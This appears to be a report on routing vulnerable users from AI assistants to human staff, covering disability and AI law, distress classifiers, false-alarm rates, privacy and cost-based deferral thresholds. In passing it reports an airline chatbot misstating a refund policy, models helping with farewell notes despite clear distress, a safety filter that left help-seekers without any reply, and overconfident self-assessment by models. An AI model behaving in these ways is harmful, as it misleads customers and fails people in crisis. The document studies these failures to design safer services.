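EU equality law on disability mainly covers work and vocational training, so a disabled tenant's rights come mostly from national law. The European Accessibility Act has applied since 28 June 2025 to banking, online sales, telecoms and some other consumer services, and a separate directive covers public bodies' websites and apps. Both focus more on whether people can use the technology than on whether they can reach staff.

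American law relies more on requests. The Fair Housing Act, as amended in 1988, bars landlords from refusing reasonable accommodations in their rules or services when a disabled person needs them to have an equal opportunity to enjoy a home. The housing and justice departments said in a 2004 joint statement that a request doesn't have to be in writing or use the words "reasonable accommodation", and that undue delay can amount to refusal.

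A tenant who types, "My hands shake too much for the online form, can I do it by phone?" is requesting an accommodation. If the assistant replies with a link to the form, the landlord may have refused the request without any employee knowing about it. The assistant should send every message of this kind to staff, even if it could explain the form well.

Colleges that take federal money have a similar duty under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, and the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 covers public colleges and most private ones. Both laws require colleges to communicate with disabled people as effectively as with everyone else. A public college must also give primary consideration to the kind of help the person asks for, so if a blind student asks for a phone call, having an accessible chatbot isn't enough reason to refuse.

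### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act binds organisations that supply or use AI systems in the EU, including some based elsewhere. Its rules take effect in stages, and in 2026 the EU changed some of the dates through an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. That regulation took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

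The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities has applied since 2 February 2025. It covers AI that exploits someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation in a way that materially distorts their behaviour and causes or is likely to cause significant harm, even if nobody intended that effect. An assistant tuned to press tenants in arrears to sign away their tenancies might well be covered, but one that merely fails to notice that a tenant is ill is not. The amendments added further bans from 2 December 2026 on AI that makes child abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent (AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* summarises them), but these have little to do with customer service.

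Article 50's disclosure rule affects almost every assistant. Suppliers must design systems that talk to people so that users know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Users must be told no later than the first interaction, in a form that disabled people can use. The deadline was 2 August 2026, which Tech Jacks Solutions, writing before the amendments became law, listed among the dates that would not change. A notice alone does little for someone in distress. It is more useful as a prompt to ask for a person, so it makes sense to put the offer of human help right beside it.

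The AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed this requirement. The duties for uses listed in Annex III were due on 2 August 2026 and now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The organisation will have to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. They must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it too much, and override or stop it.

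Most assistants that only answer questions are not on the list. Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* includes recruitment, credit scoring, law enforcement and education among the listed uses, but "education" refers to uses such as deciding admissions, marking work and watching for cheating in exams. An assistant that tells students when the library opens is not covered, and a private landlord's assistant that books repairs generally isn't either. Public authorities need to be more careful, because the list includes systems that evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, and systems that sort emergency calls. An assistant that only gathers facts for a benefits officer might qualify for the exemption for preparatory tasks, but not if it profiles the person.

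This leaves a large gap in protection for vulnerable people. A chatbot that wrongly tells a tenant to move out can do more harm than many of the systems the Act lists, but the Act requires little of it beyond disclosure.

The UK has no equivalent statute. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the British position "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* and asked the government to legislate. The US has no federal disclosure rule for customer service chatbots either, though some states have their own. Utah businesses must disclose that they use AI if a customer clearly asks, and Maine requires a notice where a reasonable consumer might mistake the chatbot for a human.

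### A right to reach a person

Spain has gone furthest. Its Law 10/2025, published in the official gazette on 27 December 2025 (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025), forbids companies to use automated answering as their only form of customer service. A company with a chatbot must let customers ask for a person from the main menu at any point in the conversation. That person has to reply in real time and identify themselves. Companies must meet 95% of these requests "on average" in under three minutes, an odd wording that will probably cause disputes about the slowest cases. Customers unhappy with the first staff member can ask for a supervisor, and companies may not cut customers off for having waited too long.

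The law also requires companies to presume, for access to customer service, that customers are vulnerable if they say so, without requiring proof. Disabled people and people aged 65 or over get priority on the phone. Companies must train both the people who answer the phones and those who design their automated systems in serving vulnerable customers. In a dispute, the company must prove that it complied.

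The law covers utilities, transport, post, telecoms and finance, though telecoms and finance mainly follow their own sector's rules. It also covers other companies selling to consumers if they have at least 250 workers or exceed a limit on turnover or assets. This could include a large commercial landlord or private university, but not a landlord with six flats. The law came into force on 28 December 2025, and companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt, as the law firm Monlex told its clients.

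Across the EU, a narrower right has applied since 19 June 2026. Someone buying a financial service at a distance can ask for a human if the firm uses a chatbot or similar tool. The right applies before the contract is made and, in justified cases, afterwards.

UK law gives people no general right to speak to a human. Social housing residents in England come close to having one when they complain, because the Housing Ombudsman's code, statutory since April 2024, requires landlords to accept complaints through different channels and to anticipate the adjustments residents may need.

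In the US, the right to be transferred to a person is still a proposal. Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act in July 2025. It would require companies to tell callers when they are dealing with AI and to transfer them to a person in the United States on request. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027. It is also meant to protect jobs, so it would do less for a tenant using a landlord's web chat than for someone ringing a large call centre.

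### Who pays for a wrong answer

The best-known case is from Canada. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that people who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for the refund in time, but Air Canada refused. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

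British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body for small disputes, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

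Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a misleading statement, a failure to take reasonable care over it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. The airline said Moffatt could have found the right policy by following the link. The tribunal saw no reason a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another wasn't. It awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 in total with interest and fees.

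Lawyers cite the case far more often than its legal weight justifies. The tribunal's decisions bind no other court, even in British Columbia, and the airline submitted little evidence. A prominent warning beside the chat might have made it less reasonable for Moffatt to rely on the chatbot's answer. Moffatt also had a screenshot, which many people in a crisis wouldn't think to take. Still, the tribunal relied on ordinary principles that English and American courts also recognise, and a company would have a weak defence almost anywhere if it argued that it wasn't responsible for what its chatbot said.

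British students may have a simpler route under the Consumer Rights Act 2015. What a trader tells a consumer about a service can become a binding term if the consumer takes it into account when deciding to buy. A university whose assistant promises an applicant a work placement could therefore have to provide one. EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new product liability directive that treats software as a product. It covers injury, including recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, but a family that lost only money because of a wrong deadline couldn't use it.

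An organisation that pays for such a mistake may not be able to recover the money from its supplier. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. The Illinois voucher settlement bound the supplier too, but only because the claimants had sued it.

### The duties side by side

| Duty | Trigger | Required human action |
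|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for automated decisions (UK GDPR, since 5 February 2026) | A machine alone takes a significant decision about someone, using personal data | If the person asks, a trained reviewer who can change the decision looks at it, normally within a month |
| Limits on using sensitive data (UK GDPR, since 5 February 2026) | The same, and the decision rests partly on health or other sensitive data | A person takes the decision, unless one of the legal exceptions applies |
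| Limits on automated decisions (EU GDPR, since May 2018) | A machine alone takes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A person takes the decision unless an exception applies, and under the contract and consent exceptions one must intervene on request |
| Anticipatory adjustments (Equality Act 2010, Great Britain) | Using the assistant would put disabled people at a substantial disadvantage | Staff set up another way in before anyone asks, with a person at the other end where that is reasonable |
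| Reasonable accommodation (US housing and education law) | A disabled person asks for a change, in any words | Staff consider the request promptly and agree if it is reasonable |
| Disclosure (EU AI Act, since 2 August 2026) | Someone starts talking to an assistant | None, but the person must know that it is a machine |
| Human oversight (EU AI Act, from 2 December 2027) | The system has a listed high-risk use, such as judging eligibility for benefits | Trained staff with real authority monitor the system and can override or stop it |
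| Access to a person (Spain, companies to comply by 28 December 2026) | A customer of a covered company asks for a person | Someone replies in real time, in most cases within three minutes |
| Access to a person (EU financial services sold at a distance, since 19 June 2026) | A consumer dealing with a chatbot asks for a human | A member of staff steps in before the contract and, in justified cases, after it |
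| Liability for misleading answers (common law, as in *Moffatt*) | Someone reasonably relies on a careless wrong answer and loses by it | None in advance, but the organisation may have to pay compensation |

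## Recognising that a particular person needs staff

A tenant who is moving for a new job and someone whose mother held the tenancy and died last month might both ask the assistant, "When do I have to hand back the keys?" The question is routine for the first person, but for the second it could be the first step towards losing a home they may have a right to keep.

Routing questions by type meets only the needs shared by everyone who asks them, so the service also has to learn something about the person. It can ask everyone about their needs, wait for people to request staff, check its existing records, or look for signs in the conversation. Each method misses people another might find, so a service needs more than one.

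### Asking everyone an open question

The assistant could ask every user something like "Is there anything we should know about your situation, or anything that would make this easier for you?" This avoids singling anyone out or relying on software to infer who needs help. Adding a few examples, such as a phone call, an interpreter, large print or more time, helps because people often don't know what they can ask for.

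People who have just opened the chat want their answer and will probably skip the question. It may work better to ask after the first answer, and again if the conversation turns to arrears, eviction or leaving a course.

An open question misses people who don't think they need help, people who fear what a landlord or college might do with the answer, and anyone whose partner is reading the screen. It will also miss some people who have asked for adjustments before and got nothing, and the Housing Ombudsman's evidence suggests there are many of them. If a tenant replies "I came out of hospital yesterday" and the assistant carries on as before, asking has probably done more harm than good.

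### Requests for a person

A request for staff is the clearest of the four signals, and the assistant should act on it without asking for a reason. These requests are hard to recognise because few people type "transfer me to an agent". They write "is anyone there", "can someone ring me" or "you're not listening", or they send the same question three times. Letting the assistant try once more before handing over raises the containment rate, but it teaches people that asking for staff doesn't work.

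A service that hands people to staff only when they ask misses those who don't know that staff are available and those who are too ill or frightened to insist. Confident people are better at getting past a chatbot, so much of the staff's time may go to people who would have coped anyway.

Sometimes a parent, neighbour or support worker makes the request. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, has separate procedures for safety concerns that reach it through user reports or third-party referrals rather than its automated detection. A landlord needs something similar, even if only a phone number that a worried neighbour can find.

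### Existing records

A landlord may already know that a tenant has a hoist in the bathroom, and a college may know that a student gets extra time in exams. If the person has signed in, the assistant can use this information without making them explain it again.

Records describe the past, and usually only one person. A tenancy file covers whoever signed the agreement and may not mention the grandchild with asthma who moved in last spring. New tenants have almost no history. A college's disability notes may be in a system the assistant can't reach, and the assistant can't link someone who hasn't signed in to any record. An empty file is therefore not evidence that a person is safe. Old records can also lead to unnecessary referrals. Someone whose file mentions a breakdown in 2019 doesn't need staff to answer every question about bin collection.

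### How a classifier reads a conversation

The remaining source is the conversation. People mention a hearing date, a bereavement or a partner who has taken their keys, often while asking about something else. Staff notice many of these remarks, but an assistant needs a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as "may need staff" and "no sign of it".

The simplest classifier looks for words and phrases on a list. A more flexible type converts the text into a long series of numbers, with similar numbers for passages with similar meanings, and compares it with examples that people have labelled. It then gives the conversation a score and flags it if the score is above a cut-off chosen by the organisation. Another method is to give a large language model the conversation and a written definition of what to look for, and ask whether the conversation fits the definition.

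Word lists can still be useful. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* describes a list adapted to how teenagers type. Researchers tested it on 171,468 entries from 22 young people aged 13 to 18. Trained raters had marked 749 of the entries as suicide-related. The list found 86% of those, and 57% of its flags were correct. GPT-4o mini, a small and now old language model, found the same share but raised substantially more false alarms. A landlord could build its own list from old complaints, with entries such as "bailiff" or "sleeping in the car".

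Whatever the method, the classifier should read the whole exchange every time a new message arrives, because the latest message alone may give no sign that the person needs staff. For example, a tenant might write that the heating has been off since Sunday, then that the baby has a cough, then that her own inhaler has run out, and finally ask for the office opening hours.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) gives the same reason for changes to ChatGPT. After OpenAI trained it to use earlier warning signs, safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%. OpenAI designed the test conversations to be difficult, so the 50% figure does not measure improvement in ordinary use.

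Language models get worse at detecting suicidal thoughts as the conversation they read gets longer. Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, inserted 400 statements, some with suicidal thoughts and some without, up to 200 speaker turns into therapy transcripts and synthetic ones. They asked 49 language models and eight clinicians to say which statements contained suicidal thoughts. Models from every family did worse when the statements came later in the conversation, while the clinicians' average score stayed at 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Even so, eight of the nine proprietary models still beat the clinicians at 200 turns.

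The content that preceded the statement mattered more than length alone. When Kalinich and colleagues repeated the instructions, the leading models recovered a median of 89% of the lost performance in the therapy transcripts. Designers can easily do the same by restating the instruction next to the latest message. They should also keep any flag the classifier raises in force, so that later friendly messages about other topics don't cancel it.

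### Wording that defeats a classifier

Many people in trouble don't describe it directly. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?*, point out that people in private conversations often express suicidal thoughts in subtle or conflicted ways. Existing datasets come mainly from public forums such as Reddit, where people go to seek help. A tenant who writes "I won't need the flat after Friday" is probably moving, but may be considering suicide.

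Some people use a private code to talk about self-harm. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) studied real conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. One user had explained a system of shapes and colours in which black meant "intensely thinking of it" and red meant "about to do it". When the user later wrote only in the code, the safety classifier did not trigger. The messages did not mention self-harm, and only someone who remembered the explanation could have understood them.

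Distress can be harder to recognise when someone writes in a second language. "I am tired of living here" could be a complaint about damp or a literal translation of something much more serious, and automatic translation may remove the original tone. People with limited English also tend to ask only the practical question, because that is the part they know how to write.

Communication disabilities can cause a classifier to miss distress or to see it where there is none. Someone with aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke, may manage only "heating no. cold. bad". An autistic student may report an emergency in a flat, matter-of-fact tone. A classifier trained to recognise distress from fluent, emotional writing may give both messages a low score, yet treat someone's habitual bluntness as a crisis. There is very little evidence on how often this happens, so an organisation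 has to test its classifier on messages from people like its own users.

### What the detection studies measured

Most of the research concerns suicide and self-harm, so it is an imperfect guide to recognising when a tenant facing eviction needs staff. It does show how well detection works in an area where developers have tried hard.

Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, wrote 112 fictional psychiatric cases at four levels of urgency, with help from language models. For each case, a chatbot got one message containing every fact it needed and had to say how soon the person should be seen. The chatbots underestimated the urgency in 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%, with an uncertainty range of about 2% to 16%), each time recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. In these trials,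 they often recognised that the person was deteriorating badly but treated the lack of suicidal intent or violence as a reason to wait.

Of the chatbots' 786 wrong answers, 763 rated the case as too urgent. They were right on only about a fifth of the cases that called for an assessment within a week. They also reported high confidence in every emergency they missed, so a rule that sends only low-confidence cases to staff would have caught none of them. The test messages had a median length of 564 words, and real people rarely put everything into one message, so results in practice could well be worse.

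AI models seem to be generally weak at judging cases of middling severity. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a 2026 review, reports that chatbots perform adequately at the extremes of risk but fail systematically in between. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* used 100 transcripts from a German youth crisis line and found accuracy close to chance for moderate risk. Human experts find these cases hard too. The clinicians who rated the cases for Weilnhammer and colleagues agreed with each other only 63% of the time. People in the middle are probably the largest group that staff at a housing or student service could help, since someone who says outright that they want to die is comparatively easy to spot.

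Studies of real conversations are rarer. Stamatis and colleagues, most of whom work for the company that makes the chatbot Ash, sampled 20,000 of its sessions from late 2025. A language model, used as a second detector, flagged 800 of them. The safety classifier had already caught 456 of these. Clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 80. Even if all 456 were genuine, the classifier had missed about one in seven of the genuine cases among the flagged sessions. The chatbot had still given crisis information in 77 of the 80, which is a good reason to have more than one layer of protection.

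Clinicians also checked 600 randomly chosen sessions. Six contained genuine risk, and the second detector had flagged all six, along with five that did not. Six cases are too few to show that it catches everything, and the confidence interval for its detection rate goes as low as 54%.

The evidence on abuse is weaker. *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* tested GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, both now old, on short accounts drawn from people's own experiences. Both models detected risk accurately overall, but did worse on suicidality than on partner violence or substance misuse. However, an account written for a study is likely to name the violence, while a tenant who asks how to take someone off a joint tenancy may not mention it.

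Few studies compare groups of users, but *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) compares them by age. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, and the researchers scored 25 models on how much of the recommended support each reply contained. The average was 70.7% for users under 18 and 71.0% for adults. The similar scores offer limited reassurance, because the young people's conversations differed in developmental framing but didn't test what a minor needs. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a 2026 review, warns that chatbots often miss indirect language, ambiguous statements and signs spread over several messages, all of which are typical of teenagers. It also calls research on live detection in consumer chatbots "virtually nonexistent". The DistressBench conversations are only in English, so they can't show whether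 people writing in other languages fare worse.

The best model met 93.3% of the criteria for recognising the crisis, and the worst met 20.2%. But Rein and colleagues found that in 35.3% of the conversations where a model had fully recognised a crisis, it left out at least one step that the clinicians wanted, such as naming a particular crisis service. Most of these replies still offered some route to human help, but in 5.5% of a sample of 200 conversations, the model offered none at any point.

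Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations and found that most models were too willing to help with tasks such as farewell notes even when the user's distress was apparent, according to *AI safety gaps*, an Axios report by Fried and Mills (2026). An assistant could similarly explain how to end a tenancy to someone who has just said that they can't go on. The safest design is to have separate software open the handover whenever the classifier raises a flag, so that the handover doesn't depend on what the answering model writes.

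### How AI developers handle distressed users

The companies that run the largest chatbots have published some figures on how often users show signs of being vulnerable. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that was roughly 1.2 million people a week. Sharma, McCain and colleagues examined 1.5 million Claude conversations in *Who's in Charge?* (2026) and found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300.

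OpenAI's first step was a plan, announced in September 2025 in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), to send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply. OpenAI (2025) later described a router that does this in real time when a conversation shows signs of acute distress. This may well produce a better answer, but the person is still talking to a model rather than to staff.

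Anthropic runs a classifier on conversations in its Claude app. When the classifier detects possible suicidal thoughts or fiction about suicide, a banner appears with helplines for the user's country. Such broad detection makes sense because an unnecessary banner does little harm. In tests published in late 2025, the company's Opus 4.5 model responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with clear risk but in only 86% of longer scenarios, which again suggests that short tests overstate how well a system performs.

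OpenAI came closer to a real handover in May 2026 with an optional ChatGPT feature that lets adults nominate a friend or relative as a contact, who must accept (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). If an automated system detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify this contact, and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation. OpenAI then has trained reviewers look at the case, aiming to finish in less than an hour. If they agree the concern is serious, the contact gets a short message with the general reason and no transcript.

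Review works only if there are enough reviewers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that can't keep up with the disturbing messages. Alerts can also fail. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026), published in the Los Angeles Times, covers a report of such failures.

A landlord or college that builds an assistant on one of these companies' models should not assume that any of this comes with the model. The banner and the Trusted Contact reviewers are part of the companies' own apps, so a tenant using the landlord's website may have neither.

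### Why most flags can be wrong

A detector can catch nearly everyone in serious need and still be wrong most times it raises a flag. Suppose 200 of a service's 10,000 conversations involve serious need, and its detector catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,800. It finds 180 of the conversations involving serious need, misses 20, and raises 490 false alarms. Staff get 670 flags, and only about 27% of them are right.

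The cause is the base rate, the share of all conversations that involve serious need. Even a small error rate produces many false alarms when it applies to 9,800 people. OpenAI compares this to testing for rare diseases, where even a highly accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. The table varies the invented figures but keeps the detector's catch rate at 90%.

| Conversations with serious need, out of 10,000 | Share of the rest wrongly flagged | Found | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
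|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | 180 | 20 | 490 | 27% |
| 200 | 1% | 180 | 20 | 98 | 65% |
| 40 | 5% | 36 | 4 | 498 | 7% |

In the random sample of Ash sessions, where the base rate was 1%, six of the second detector's 11 flags were right. The share was that high because the detector wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the other sessions. A housing service may have a higher base rate of serious need than a general chatbot, since people often contact their landlord because something has gone wrong, but each organisation has to measure its own.

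If roughly three flags in four are wrong, a flag should trigger only actions that won't harm someone who is fine. The assistant can offer to connect the person with a member of staff and keep answering the question. It can also send the conversation to someone who will read it soon. This is worthwhile even though most flags are wrong, because reading 670 flagged conversations at three minutes each would take about 34 hours, compared with 500 hours for all 10,000.

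A flag alone should not make the assistant call the police, contact a relative, change the person's record or end the chat. One model that Rein and colleagues tested returned nothing in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a safety filter, which left people who were asking for help without a reply. The filter blocked 34.2% of the conversations in which the user became increasingly agitated, but only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide.

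Stronger action needs more evidence, usually the judgement of a member of staff who has read the exchange. Someone who writes "I'm not safe at home tonight" should reach staff at once under the rules for that kind of question, whatever the classifier's score. The conversations of the 20 people the classifier missed are among the 9,330 it did not flag, so the offer to speak to staff has to stay visible in all of them.

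### The privacy objection

Reading conversations for signs of need can harm people even when it works. Suppose a student asks about a late essay and mentions new medication, and the college's system records "probable depression". The student never told the college this, and it might be false. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the extra protection for health and other sensitive data can cover facts that someone could infer from ordinary data. An organisation that sets out to infer illness from chats should therefore assume it is creating health data and needs a specific legal basis to do so.

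In the invented example, storing every flag would put a false note of serious need on 490 people's files. Landlords decide who gets a transfer and colleges decide who may continue a course, so people have reason to worry about where such a note might go. Xu and colleagues warn that users learn which disclosures lead to restrictions. A tenant who suspects that the chat assesses her mental health may stop mentioning it, and neither the classifier nor the staff can then help. Xu and colleagues borrow the term "pathogenic vulnerability" from philosophy for this kind of harm, which comes from measures meant to protect people.

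One option is to rely more on open questions, because people who answer them know what they have disclosed and can choose how much to say. The organisation should explain next to the question who will see the answer and what will happen as a result.

Recording only the adjustment, and not the diagnosis, reveals less about a person, but a note that someone needs a sign language interpreter still shows fairly clearly that they are deaf, so access to such notes still needs to be restricted.

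People should be able to see and correct what the organisation has recorded about them. Otherwise a tenant who struggled to read after a stroke may still get phone calls years later, when she would prefer texts. Automated notes especially need checking. OpenAI lets ChatGPT carry short safety summaries from one conversation to the next, for a limited time and only for serious concerns. In the company's own tests, these summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which is good but leaves room for errors in notes about people in crisis.

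Detection is still worth keeping, because some of the people in the greatest danger won't answer an open question, and signs in the conversation may be the only way to find them. A reasonable compromise is to tell users that software looks for signs of serious danger, use the result during that conversation to offer contact with staff, and delete it soon afterwards unless a member of staff has taken on the case. An organisation that only wants to know how common serious need is can count cases without keeping names.

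## Setting the confidence level below which a case goes to staff

Fixed rules send some types of case to staff however confident the assistant is, including those of a tenant who is locked out or a student who isn't safe at home. Most messages are less clear-cut. For example, a tenant might ask whether a letter about a rent increase needs a reply, and the assistant might have an answer that is probably right. The organisation has to decide how confident the assistant must be to answer without staff, and that depends on what the person would lose if the answer were wrong.

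### Weighing a wrong answer against a handover

Let p be the chance that the assistant's answer is right, w the cost of a wrong answer, and s the cost of a handover, including staff time and any harm from waiting. Over many similar questions the assistant is wrong in a share 1 − p of them, so answering costs (1 − p) × w on average. If staff are always right, a handover costs s. Handing over is therefore the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × w is greater than s, which rearranges to:

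p < 1 − s/w

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as a handover, the assistant should answer only when it has at least a 90% chance of being right. If a wrong answer is less bad than a handover, the threshold drops below zero, so the assistant should always answer.

In practice staff are right only with some chance q, so a handover costs s + (1 − q) × w, and the assistant should hand over when:

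q − p > s/w

The left side is the accuracy that staff would add. The right side is the cost of the handover as a fraction of the harm it might prevent.

Suppose the assistant has a 0.90 chance of answering correctly (p), staff have a 0.97 chance (q), and staff time costs £8 per case (s). If a wrong answer would cost a tenant £40 (w), perhaps through a wasted trip and some lost pay, the assistant should answer, because s/w is 0.20 and staff would raise the chance of a correct answer by only 0.07. Including the expected loss from mistakes, answering costs £4 on average and handing over costs £9.20. If a wrong answer to the same question would cost another tenant an £800 deposit, s/w is only 0.01, so the assistant should hand over, at an average cost of £32 instead of £80. With these figures, the assistant should hand over when w is above s/(q − p), or about £114.

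Signs of vulnerability in a record or a conversation are mainly a reason to raise w for that conversation. They can also be a reason to lower p, because someone who is too ill to explain the problem properly gives the assistant less information.

The harm from a handover also varies between people. A student who asks on Friday night about a hardship fund that closes on Sunday would lose the grant by waiting until Monday for staff, so s is at least as large as w and the assistant should answer. The formula treats answering and handing over as alternatives, but the assistant can often give the deadline and also refer the case to staff, which removes most of the harm of waiting from s.

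If the assistant is more accurate than staff on some kind of question, q − p is negative and the formula never favours a handover. The person may still want one or have a legal right to one. The organisation needs to measure q as well as p, because staff accuracy also varies by type of question.

### From Chow's reject option to learning to defer

Engineers faced the same choice with machines that read printed characters, which can either guess at a smudged letter or reject it and leave it to a person. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derived the best rule for rejecting and described how errors fall as rejections rise. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and c for a rejection, the machine should guess only when its confidence in its best guess exceeds 1 − c. The first formula above is Chow's rule with c = s/w.

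*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that to apply the rule when c is 0.2, a program only has to know whether its confidence is above 0.8, because 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. Confidence estimates therefore only have to be accurate near the threshold. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a cost that varies from case to case, which a service for vulnerable people needs.

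In selective prediction, a related approach, the organisation sets a maximum error rate for the answers the system gives instead of a penalty for rejection, and the system answers as many questions as it can within that limit. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that this leads to the same kind of rule as Chow's, with a cut-off on the expected harm of each answer. But a single error target is an average across the whole service, so it gives the weakest protection to the people with most to lose. If half the answers have a 98% chance of being right and half have 82%, the service meets a 90% accuracy target, but the tenant with £800 at stake needs an answer with at least a 96% chance of being right.

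None of this accounts for who receives the rejected case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced "learning to defer", in which a system takes account of the human decision-maker's strengths and weaknesses as well as its own. The paper showed that the older approach is a special case of this, in which the human does equally well on every case. In the paper's example, a program that is bad at spotting melanomas without pigment should normally pass these to a doctor, but not if the doctor is even worse at spotting them. Similarly, if staff treat one group unfairly, sending them more of that group's cases could do harm.

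Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the simplest form of the rule used above. When all errors are equally serious, the model should defer if its confidence is no higher than the expert's chance of being right, and designers can add a penalty for asking the expert. Mozannar and Sontag also allow for experts who have information the model lacks, such as a housing officer who can open the tenancy file.

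Much of this theory assumes that the same experts are always available. Montreuil (2026), in *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer*, is still working on cases where availability changes, such as a housing office that closes at five.

### Leaving the decision to the language model

The easiest design is to tell the language model to hand a case to staff when it is unsure. *Act or Escalate?* tested how eight models from four families make that choice, using five tasks built from records of human decisions. The models had to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender had approved a loan, whether people had labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, which of two films someone would prefer, and, only as a side check, whom people wanted a self-driving car to save in a crash.

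Each test had two turns. The model first made a prediction, usually with a statistic that showed how reliable it was likely to be (for example, 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan). It then chose whether to act on the prediction or escalate to a person. The researchers used these choices to work out each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it escalated half the time.

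The implicit thresholds ran from 53% to over 100%. A figure over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate most cases even if its prediction were certain to be right. Thresholds did not consistently rise or fall with model size. GPT-5-nano's threshold was 91% and the larger GPT-5-mini's was 53%, while in the Qwen3.5 family the smaller model's was 56% and the larger one's was 81%. The models were given no information about how serious a mistake would be in these runs, so none of the thresholds was wrong in itself. But a landlord that replaced one model with a larger version could change who reaches staff without changing the model's instructions.

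The researchers also ran the tests without the statistic and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its choices. These estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, although the models' actual average accuracy was between 75% and 80%. Models were overconfident in two thirds of the 304 combinations of model and test condition. A model's overconfidence did not predict its threshold, so an organisation has to measure both.

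Instructions helped some models decide when to escalate. If a wrong decision is four times as bad as an escalation, a model should escalate when its confidence is below 75%. Qwen3.5-9B initially made the right choice in 62% of cases. Telling it this ratio or letting it reason at length made almost no difference, but doing both raised the figure to 78.8%. Doing both raised GPT-5-mini's figure from 64.7% to 87.1%.

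Training worked best. After the researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on examples with the expected-cost calculation written out, it chose correctly in almost every test, including those on the film task, which they had kept out of its training. When they removed the statistic, the score on the two tasks they checked fell to about 84%, and to between 48% and 68% at the four-to-one ratio. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but the score fell because it made up an accuracy figure, typically 75% to 85%.

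So a model can learn the formula, and the harder part is getting a good value of p. Comparing p with a threshold is probably better left to a few lines of ordinary code, which need no training. The experiment was simpler than a housing service's work, since every task had two possible answers and fixed penalties, and newer models have replaced the ones tested. Still, models of the same family differed, which is a good reason to test any new model before switching to it.

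### Where p comes from

*Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) compares several ways to estimate whether a model's answer is right. The most direct is to ask the model for a percentage. A designer can also repeat that request several times and average the results, or ask the model whether its answer is correct and use the probability it assigns to "yes" rather than "no".

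Another common method is to generate the answer several times and see how often the versions agree. This can catch contradictory replies like those from New York's chatbot, but not a wrong policy that the assistant repeats every time.

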